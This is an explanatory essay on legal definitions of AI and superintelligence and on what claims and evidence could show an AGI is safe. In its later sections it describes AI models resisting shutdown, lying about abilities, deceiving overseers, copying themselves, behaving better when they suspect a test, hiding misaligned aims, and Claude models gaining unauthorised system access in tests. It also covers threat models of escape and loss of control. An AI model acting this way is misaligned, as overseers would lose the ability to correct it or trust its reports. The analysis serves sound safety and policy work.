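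An ordinary spam filter meets this definition. It is a machine-based system that people have given an objective, keeping junk out of the inbox. It predicts whether each message is junk and decides which folder to put it in, which changes a virtual environment, the user's mailbox. Under the full text of the section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, AI systems also use inputs to perceive their environment, build a model from what they perceive, and use the model to work out options. A filter that learns does this too, by counting how often words such as "lottery" appear in messages users have marked as junk and using the counts to score the next message. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of addresses is a harder case, because it builds no model.

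The official definition of "Super Intelligence" therefore includes programs that sort junk mail, recommend films or estimate a driver's arrival time. Trump had signed another order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) that used the same section of the Code to define "artificial intelligence", so the two orders cover the same machines.

The order gives the new name to everything, but the White House's reasons apply only to frontier systems. It argued that the old name no longer adequately described "today's frontier systems", which do more than automate separate pieces of human thinking. This is a reasonable argument for giving those systems their own name.

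The legal effects are small so far. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order changes terminology but not which technologies federal law covers, and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, "Super Intelligence" would no longer mean the same thing as "artificial intelligence".

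Until then the order's definition is as clear as the statute behind it, but it loses the contrast that made the older word useful. Bostrom's sense of the word excludes a program that sorts mail. An official who wants to warn about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense now needs another term. Trump seemed to have the older sense in mind when he defended the new name in December. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

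Both senses now appear in a single article by Giella, which describes a White House competition in which children explore "super intelligence" and quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. The competition's sense of the term includes software as ordinary as spam filters, so a reader who applied one meaning to both passages would misunderstand either the competition or Wang's concern.

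Businesses could make a more expensive mistake about the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. A firm whose only AI is a program for sorting job applications might assume from the name that the guidance is for companies like OpenAI. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

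The next day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company in San Francisco may therefore answer to the state about its "AI" and to the federal government about its "SI", even when both terms refer to the same program.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, although not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced 12 research projects to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of them have "AI" in their names, such as the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means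 for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was discussing a frontier model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". He was defending the older meaning of "superintelligence" as a level of ability. A bill already before Congress also used the word for a level of ability, but set a much lower threshold than Lieu's phrase suggests.

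### A ban on matching people

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to count as superintelligence. The first is that it can "match or exceed" people's mental performance and abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

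Because its definition includes the word "match", the bill would ban AGI, despite its title. Most researchers use "AGI" for a system that only equals people across a broad range of tasks, and Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions of superintelligence would both exclude such a system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, leaves out "match" and paraphrases the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is roughly how most people understand superintelligence.

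It would also leave a court to decide which people the machine has to match. GPT-6 Astra very probably matches a typical adult with no special training, as the chatbots of 2023 did on a generous reading, but it falls short of the best expert in several fields. "A broad range" is just as open to argument. American courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well choose the stricter standard and decide that current models don't meet this part of the definition.

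The clause on disempowerment covers a different danger, and a system can meet either condition without meeting the other. A machine that matched experts at every mental task but could only answer written questions might be unable to overthrow anybody, yet the bill would ban it for its general ability. The bill would also ban a system built only for cyberattacks and sabotage if it could disable enough of the world's infrastructure to leave people powerless, even if it was incompetent at law, medicine and poetry. The sponsors call both superintelligence, although the second might not be general.

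Other provisions cover systems that are not yet superintelligent. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also prohibit systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another concerns hacking into computers.

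Current models come close to the first trait and may already have it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites the companies' own figures. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. These systems qualify if "automate" means doing a substantial part of the process, but not if it means doing all of it, because people still do or closely supervise most of the work.

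"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply, because the bill sets no figure. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Some people would call a doubling great, while others would require a tenfold increase.

The main criticism in Reason, a libertarian magazine, is that by the sponsors' own description, today's models already have two of the forbidden traits. In their press release, they wrote that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The magazine also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done, and that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. People could face up to 20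 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar had explained their reasons before this criticism appeared, and their explanation partly answers it. In a statement from Sanders's office, Sanders said the aim was to "ban the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar said current models are already too powerful for their makers to control properly. If that is right, covering today's AI is not a drafting error. Some people in the industry agree that a ban is needed. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

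There is also a good reason to ban the warning signs of superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. If AI that improves AI could pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, a law that covered only finished superintelligence might apply too late to be enforced. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and governments control plutonium before anyone has made a bomb with it. But plutonium is easier to control, because inspectors can weigh it and few businesses need it. The ability to speed up AI research is hard to measure, and the coding systems that have it are the same ones thousands of companies use to write ordinary software.

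Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In a podcast interview in November, he called it an important priority for the next Congress and said some Republicans might support it. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so a narrower law would have to supply a definition.

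### Counting operations and naming dangers

Lawmakers can avoid much of this trouble by leaving out "AGI" and "superintelligence". One alternative is to classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to report to the government on models that they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses the same figure to identify the systems that developers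 would have to submit for government evaluation. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the company can try to rebut this.

A company can estimate the number of training operations before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Nobody has to define intelligence or choose which humans to compare a model with. But the number of operations is only loosely related to a model's ability. As training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with far fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold. American officials had this problem in the 1990s with their limit on exports of fast computers. A count of training operations also leaves out improvements made after training, such as the memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score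 on ARC-AGI-3.

The table applies the wordings to four systems. The answers are inferences from the definitions, and no court or agency has ruled on them.

| System | "Super Intelligence" under Trump's order? | Banned by the Sanders–Casar bill? | More than 10²⁶ training operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Arguably | Probably |
| A machine that outthinks every expert, trained cheaply | Yes | Yes | No |
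| A poor chatbot, trained wastefully | Yes | Probably no | Yes |

Training Astra probably took more than 10²⁶ operations, because OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would pass that total in under twelve days if they all worked on a single training run.

Another approach is to name the dangerous abilities. Biden's order also defined a class of "dual-use" models partly by whether they could enable powerful cyberattacks, escape human control through deception, or make it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This definition is much closer to the harm lawmakers want to prevent, and would catch the cheaply trained machine in the table if it had any of these abilities. But developers can't test for them with confidence until they have trained at least part of the model, by which time the danger may already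 exist. The wording can also be as vague as "AGI". "Substantially easier" needs a figure, as does "greatly accelerate". The precursors in the Sanders–Casar bill are also named abilities, and they have caused as much argument as the word "superintelligence" in the bill's title.

Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, which officials call frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that a group including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury is to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide whether a model qualifies as a frontier model. Developers who take part can ask in advance whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.

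Secrecy has one advantage, since a company can't train its model to do well or badly on questions it has never seen. Otherwise the arrangement resembles the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft created in 2025. A body with the authority to decide gives a definite answer about each model, but outsiders can't check the answer or learn from it what "frontier" means.

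## What "safe" could mean when said of AGI

Lawmakers and companies have argued mostly about which machines count as AGI or superintelligence. No definition of AGI determines whether such a machine is safe.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, judging by society's current values. By this definition a car can be safe even though cars kill people. ISO/IEC warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and advises writers to avoid the word where they can. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example, because a helmet protects the head but can't guarantee that the wearer won't be hurt.

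### Five blanks to fill in

The sentence "this AGI is safe" doesn't specify which harms count, who might suffer them, over what period, in what use, or how likely they are allowed to be. An engineer could test or dispute a complete version, such as "If law firms use this system to draft contracts for a year, the chance that it leaks any client's secrets is below one in a million."

Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an expert report's three categories of possible harm: malicious use, such as bioterrorism; malfunctions, which range from product faults and bias to loss of control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. An AGI that never malfunctioned and refused to help criminals could still cause mass unemployment.

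Safety also depends on who is at risk. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to consider vulnerable consumers, who face more danger because of their age, health or inability to get safety information. A chatbot that is harmless to a typical adult may be dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

The period a risk estimate covers matters because small risks add up. Suppose an AGI brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%. That leaves a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. A company could quote the yearly figure and a critic the fifty-year figure for the same AGI, and both would be correct.

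Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. People who work on large general-purpose models more often ask "upstream" questions about the model itself, whatever its later use, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. AGI makes the downstream approach difficult because nobody can list all the uses of a machine that can do most things.

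The last blank is the acceptable probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Journalists often print these numbers side by side, although they don't all refer to the same harm or the same period. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, though inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty.

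The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the reactor comparison to set a limit on acceptable risk. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. These figures imply a present risk of about 0.1%, far below Amodei's estimate.

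Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said a company must show that it expects less than one reactor meltdown in 10,000 years, in a debate published as Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. That standard is a thousand times looser than Russell's, so the reactor comparison doesn't produce a single limit for AI. The risks can also be compared by expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of extinction means eight expected deaths a year, far fewer than lightning causes. A yearly risk of 0.1% means eight million. These averages understate the loss, since extinction would also prevent every later generation.

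The acceptable probability of a harm depends on how bad it is, because people can tolerate a wrong legal citation far more often than a pandemic. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set "acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

### A guarantee or a threshold

Some people want no risk of catastrophe at all. Their best argument is that societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, but nobody can learn from an irreversible one. Seat belts and speed limits, for example, came after people had died in car crashes. Tegmark argues that this approach works only while a society can survive its mistakes, which is why governments don't let people buy hydrogen bombs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asks for slightly less. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wants society to make sure that the probability of extinction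 is "infinitesimal". His standard is more usable, because every working machine carries some risk, so a demand for zero would exclude every AGI, however good the evidence for its safety.

Anyone who accepts a risk above zero needs a threshold. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses one far laxer than Russell's. He calls an AGI safe if deploying it is no more than 50% likely to kill over a billion people. A system with a 40% chance of killing two billion people would count as safe, although the expected toll is 800 million. Soares isn't recommending that anyone launch such a system. He takes the threshold from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that with existing techniques a powerful AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting to anything better than certain death.

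Soares compares making AGI safe to building a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. A single answer is almost worthless, but an engineer can run the circuit ten thousand times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time. He thinks that anyone who got a powerful AGI down to a 50% chance of disaster would similarly have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the chance much further. He does not ask for proof of safety, and doubts that researchers can prove much about such systems.

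Majority voting works only if the errors are largely independent. In the forum discussion of Soares's post, David Johnston asked whose probability the 50% is, and whether two such AGIs launched in parallel universes, with minor random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing over a billion people. They would if the launches were independent, like coin tosses. But if the 50% expresses ignorance about whether a safety method works at all, both launches succeed or both fail. Soares wasn't proposing repeated launches, but his claim that the remaining work would be easy depends on which of these the 50% means. If it expresses ignorance, builders have to find out whether the method works, because refining it won't reduce the risk.

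### Safe and useless, or safe and useful

A developer can meet any safety threshold by keeping the machine weak or confining it. Soares therefore also requires the AGI to be capable of a "pivotal act" that ends the "acute risk period", the time during which somebody else could deploy an AGI that kills everyone. He points out that people can already build AI that won't destroy the world if it doesn't have to meet this condition. He worries that the word "safety" lets researchers replace a hard problem with an easy one by building something harmless and arguing that it counts as an AGI.

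A commenter called aogara disagreed with the idea of a decisive act, describing safety as "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes" through several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment. aogara expected governments and companies to keep stronger AI than individuals have, which they could use to contain dangerous systems. Rob Bensinger, defending Soares, agreed that safety needs an ongoing process but thought it had to begin with something fast and decisive. Otherwise, he argued, AGI would spread until someone could train a world-destroying system on a home computer. The two sides were in effect considering different periods. Soares's 50% covers a single deployment, while aogara's process has to hold for as long as AGIs exist, so even a small yearly failure rate would matter.

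Soares also regards safety as a proxy for the real goal, that "things go great in the long run". In the same discussion, Aleksi Maunu had trouble finding cases where safety and that goal conflict, but suggested permanent surveillance that stops anyone from developing advanced AI. Another reader suggested economic stagnation. Either could prevent an AI catastrophe but leave people much worse off. Maunu still defended the narrower goal of safety, because people who disagree about what a great future would be can agree on preventing a disaster.

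In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the conditions that Soares combines. He uses "Safety" to mean avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. "Benefits" means that some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases, whether or not they use it. He then asks whether anyone has built superintelligent agents, and whether people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

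| Outcome | Loss of control avoided? | Superintelligent agents built? | Main abilities safely usable? | Main benefits available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | No | Either | Either | Either |
| Avoiding the problem | Yes | No | Not applicable | Only by other means |
| Handling it | Yes | Yes | No | Only by other means |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Carlsmith wrote, the world was still avoiding the problem. A laboratory that could safely use a superintelligence only for mathematical research would be handling it. The "other means" of getting the main benefits of superintelligence include AI systems that aren't agents, agents with narrow abilities, and people with enhanced minds. If these don't supply the main benefits, Carlsmith calls the result a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary. The best argument for weak or confined AI is that people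 who give up the benefits now may still get them later, but they can't undo a loss of control. But they might need a superintelligence's help to stay safe, for instance against a rogue system built by someone less careful.

Carlsmith and Soares would classify some possible systems differently. An AGI that took over the world without killing anyone would be safe by Soares's definition but not by Carlsmith's. If an AI general obeyed a dictator's order to fight a war that killed two billion people, Soares would have to call the AI unsafe, but Carlsmith wouldn't count the war as a loss of control, because somebody intended it.

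Carlsmith's "Safety" is also an outcome rather than a level of risk. A developer who took a 50% risk of losing control and got lucky would still have achieved it. Calling an AGI safe beforehand still requires an estimate of the probability of losing control.

Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense does not end the danger, because one company could solve it while another company's rogue system was already loose. He considers several stricter standards, including safety for the next few decades, safety forever, and safety that lets careful developers keep up with reckless competitors, and adopts none of them. He wants people to be able to get safe superintelligent help with those later problems, even if that help is a warning that nobody can safely build anything more powerful. He also worries that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, confining, monitoring and altering them to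 protect people may wrong them.

### Four hard cases

**An AI that does nothing** meets any limit on the harm a machine may cause, but Soares would call it useless. Whether it is even harmless depends on where people install it. An air traffic control system that did nothing while two planes converged would be deadly.

An AGI with no aims of its own could still help a user make a weapon by answering questions about growing a virus. This wouldn't violate "Safety" as Carlsmith defines it, because he sets misuse aside. ISO/IEC requires the writers of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses the supplier didn't intend but could expect from predictable human behaviour. The phrase fits accidents, such as a toddler swallowing a battery, better than it fits terrorism, but a company with a billion users can predict that a few of them will try to make a weapon.

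**Many copies** of an AI can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. Suppose a company runs a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 63%. If the whole risk comes from one shared flaw, the chance stays at one in a million, but if the flaw does cause a failure, all the copies fail at once. The safety of the whole group therefore depends on how many copies there are and how their failures are related, as well as on how safe each copy is. Carlsmith adds that rogue systems could end up with all the power without coordinating, just as humans became the dominant species without any single group planning it.

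**An AI that is safe until someone retrains it** might refuse to help with weapons today and agree next month. The danger depends on who can retrain it. If the model runs only on its maker's computers, the company's staff and anyone who breaks in could do so. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power could. ISO/IEC would count this risk, since its guide covers a product's complete life cycle, including maintenance and disposal. The bill from Sanders and Casar would too, because it covers systems that people can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level of ability.

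### Whether safety belongs to the model

In all four cases, the answer depends on facts outside the machine. This supports an argument that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in March 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about an AI's safety are meaningful only if they specify a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Such an email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click on a link. The harm is on the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, somebody planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology,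 and would then have to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They think people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. Companies could then check a model before releasing it, and everyone would know whom to blame if it failed.

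Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title. They write mainly about misuse, say that their point applies less strongly to accidents, and accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is useful to test and train models for safety, so the practical disagreement is mostly about where to put the most effort.

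The argument about phishing depends on the model having little context, and AI agents have more. If a criminal asks one agent to write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent has evidence of the whole fraud. The criminal could still hide it by splitting the work among several accounts, but refusals can prevent more harm when the model does more of the job. A reader of the AI Snake Oil post argued that companies that promise AGI can't easily claim that a model is as smart as a person but unable to tell what another person is using it for.

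The case for treating safety as partly a property of the model is much stronger if the model has aims of its own. A knife has no aims, so its danger depends on who holds it. But if a model tended to deceive its overseers or copy itself to other computers whenever it could, it would carry that tendency into every use, and people would have good reason to call the model itself unsafe. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* considers it "mostly a type error" to speak of a model's alignment or safety, but still makes an exception for "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", meaning models that have come to pursue goals of their own.

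That exception becomes more important as AI acts more independently. If a person must approve each of an agent's twenty steps, they can stop a bad plan at the second step. When an agent takes ten thousand steps overnight, the outcome depends much more on the agent's own tendencies.

A claim that an AGI is safe has to cover both what the system would try to do and what its situation would let it do. Carlsmith describes a range of ways people could lose control of an AI. In the hardest case for the AI, it has to break out of a high-security laboratory where people were only testing it. In the easiest, people have already handed over companies, courts and armies, and the AI only has to stop obeying. The same aims could be nearly harmless in the laboratory and catastrophic if the AI commanded an army.

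### A ban until scientists agree

On 22 October 2025, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

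The petition fills in none of the five blanks. "Safely" and "controllably" are separate conditions, since a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would be controllable but not safe for his subjects. This vagueness does little harm in a petition whose organisers say they want to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, signed it but conceded that turning it into effective policy won't be easy. A March 2026 draft Senate bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted the petition's demand for scientific consensus. The summary of the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September doesn't mention consensus, so under their plan agreement among scientists would not lift the ban.

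In his debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark said he would apply the condition by requiring companies to give a regulator quantitative evidence of harms and benefits, as drug makers do. Independent experts with no financial stake would then decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The law would specify unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Ball replied that this is a licensing system and no longer a ban. Tegmark's version also requires a panel's approval instead of the agreement of a whole field, and a panel's approval is easier to obtain. A drug regulator, for example, can approve a medicine while many doctors still have doubts.

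Ball also objected that nobody can prove a negative. American aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubts that anyone can write such a list for a machine that does almost everything, and expects that industries threatened by AI would press the regulator to count lost jobs as a harm. Tegmark answered that regulators also want to know how many hours a plane flies, on average, before something fails. Setting a maximum failure rate avoids having to prove a negative, but someone still has to choose the rate and decide which failures count.

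A consensus can include disagreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the largest AI research conference learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and openly report debate and uncertainty. Such a body could publish a range of estimates, though a headcount might mislead. Suppose ninety of a hundred experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 20%. A headcount would show broad agreement that the risk is small, even though the average estimate is 2.1%.

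Even if scientists were unanimous, they couldn't settle the matter alone, because they can estimate a risk but have no special authority over how much risk society should accept. When asked for his estimate of doom, Ball said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and considers the concept unserious. If every scientist sincerely agreed with that figure and meant it as an annual risk, it would still be 10,000 times the more lenient of Russell's limits. The public could perhaps decide what risk is tolerable through the statement's requirement for public buy-in, but the statement also asks scientists to agree on "safely", which already includes that decision.

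Ball also argues that researchers can't find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, and have to build at least large parts of it and test them in confinement. A ban on development would seem to forbid this. Either nobody gathers the evidence and the ban never ends, or only one authorised group works on superintelligence, and Ball considers such a monopoly dangerous too.

Supporters could reply that a company must calculate a reactor's risk of meltdown before building it. But nuclear engineers can do this because they understand reactor physics, while Tegmark himself says that most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people. The statement would allow researchers to study weaker systems, but they would then have to agree that their findings would still hold for a system that outperforms everybody.

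## What evidence could show that an AGI is safe

Once someone has specified what "this AGI is safe" means, evidence can count for or against the claim. If the claim is that a system leaks a client's secrets in fewer than one in a million contracts it drafts, the most direct way to check is to have it draft many contracts and count the leaks.

### Counting failures

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails once in a million runs will usually get through a thousand without trouble. Call the true failure rate p. Each run goes well with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs go well is:

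(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, and a claim of at most one in a million takes about 3 million.

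A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. If the developer retrains the system to fix the fault, the testers strictly speaking have to start again, because the earlier trials were of a different system. A company that updates its model every few months may never complete enough trials of any one version.

Counting years without a catastrophe can't establish that one is extremely unlikely. The more lenient of Russell's limits on the risk of extinction is one in 100 million per year, and supporting it would take 300 million catastrophe-free years of operation. Running 300 million copies for one year wouldn't substitute for this, because copies of the same model share the same flaws. Nobody should risk extinction to measure how likely it is. Testers can look for milder failures, such as lying to a supervisor, but they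 then need an argument about how those failures relate to the catastrophe.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 small variations of each, and a model that passes one variation almost always passes the others. The 3,000 trials then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The trials must also resemble real use. A developer can learn little about how the system would treat a fraudster from three thousand polite requests, or about how it would handle a month-long job from a million short tasks.

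Finally, evidence of safety depends on someone noticing the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company's first search of its records found three, and it found the fourth after realising that the search had missed some records. A much wider scan, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

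### Models that suspect a test

Tests may underestimate how often an AI model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Similarly, an officer who counts speeding drivers from a marked police car will undercount them, because people drive more carefully when they see the car. During 2026, several AI testers reported that frontier models often consider that they might be in a test.

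Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100 but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 99% of tests. In 3,000 trials, it would fail to suspect only about 30, and the chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The testers would probably see no failures and conclude that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, when it was actually one in 100.

A model may behave the same whether or not it notices a test, but testers who see only good behaviour can't tell whether it always behaves well or does so only when it suspects a test. In March, METR (2026) raised this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed and suspected they had missed more.

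METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Public use avoids the question of whether a test resembles real use. But it comes after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model. It also provides little evidence about how a model would act when given opportunities it hasn't yet had, such as running a power grid.

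A model can also behave worse because it wrongly believes it is being tested. In all four cases Anthropic described, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do damage it would otherwise have avoided, so testers can't assume that models will behave worse in real use than in tests.

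### Building an argument

Because trials leave these gaps, engineers in dangerous industries combine trial results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They also state their assumptions, so that a critic can challenge a particular step. Britain made offshore oil and gas operators write safety cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

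Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from many other kinds of misalignment.

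Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately used bad training methods, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each one, but "very unlikely" overall.

Combining weak evidence in this way is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding bad aims, then sees two reassuring results, each five times as likely if the model is sound as if it is hiding bad aims. The probability falls to about 5% after the first result and 1% after the second. But if the model would pass both tests for the same bad reason, such as recognising them as tests, the probability stays at about 5% after the second result. Anthropic lists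 test awareness as a limitation of its argument and says it may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude might well catch errors of reasoning, but its approval is poor evidence that Claude models have no hidden aims, because a model with such aims would have a reason to approve.

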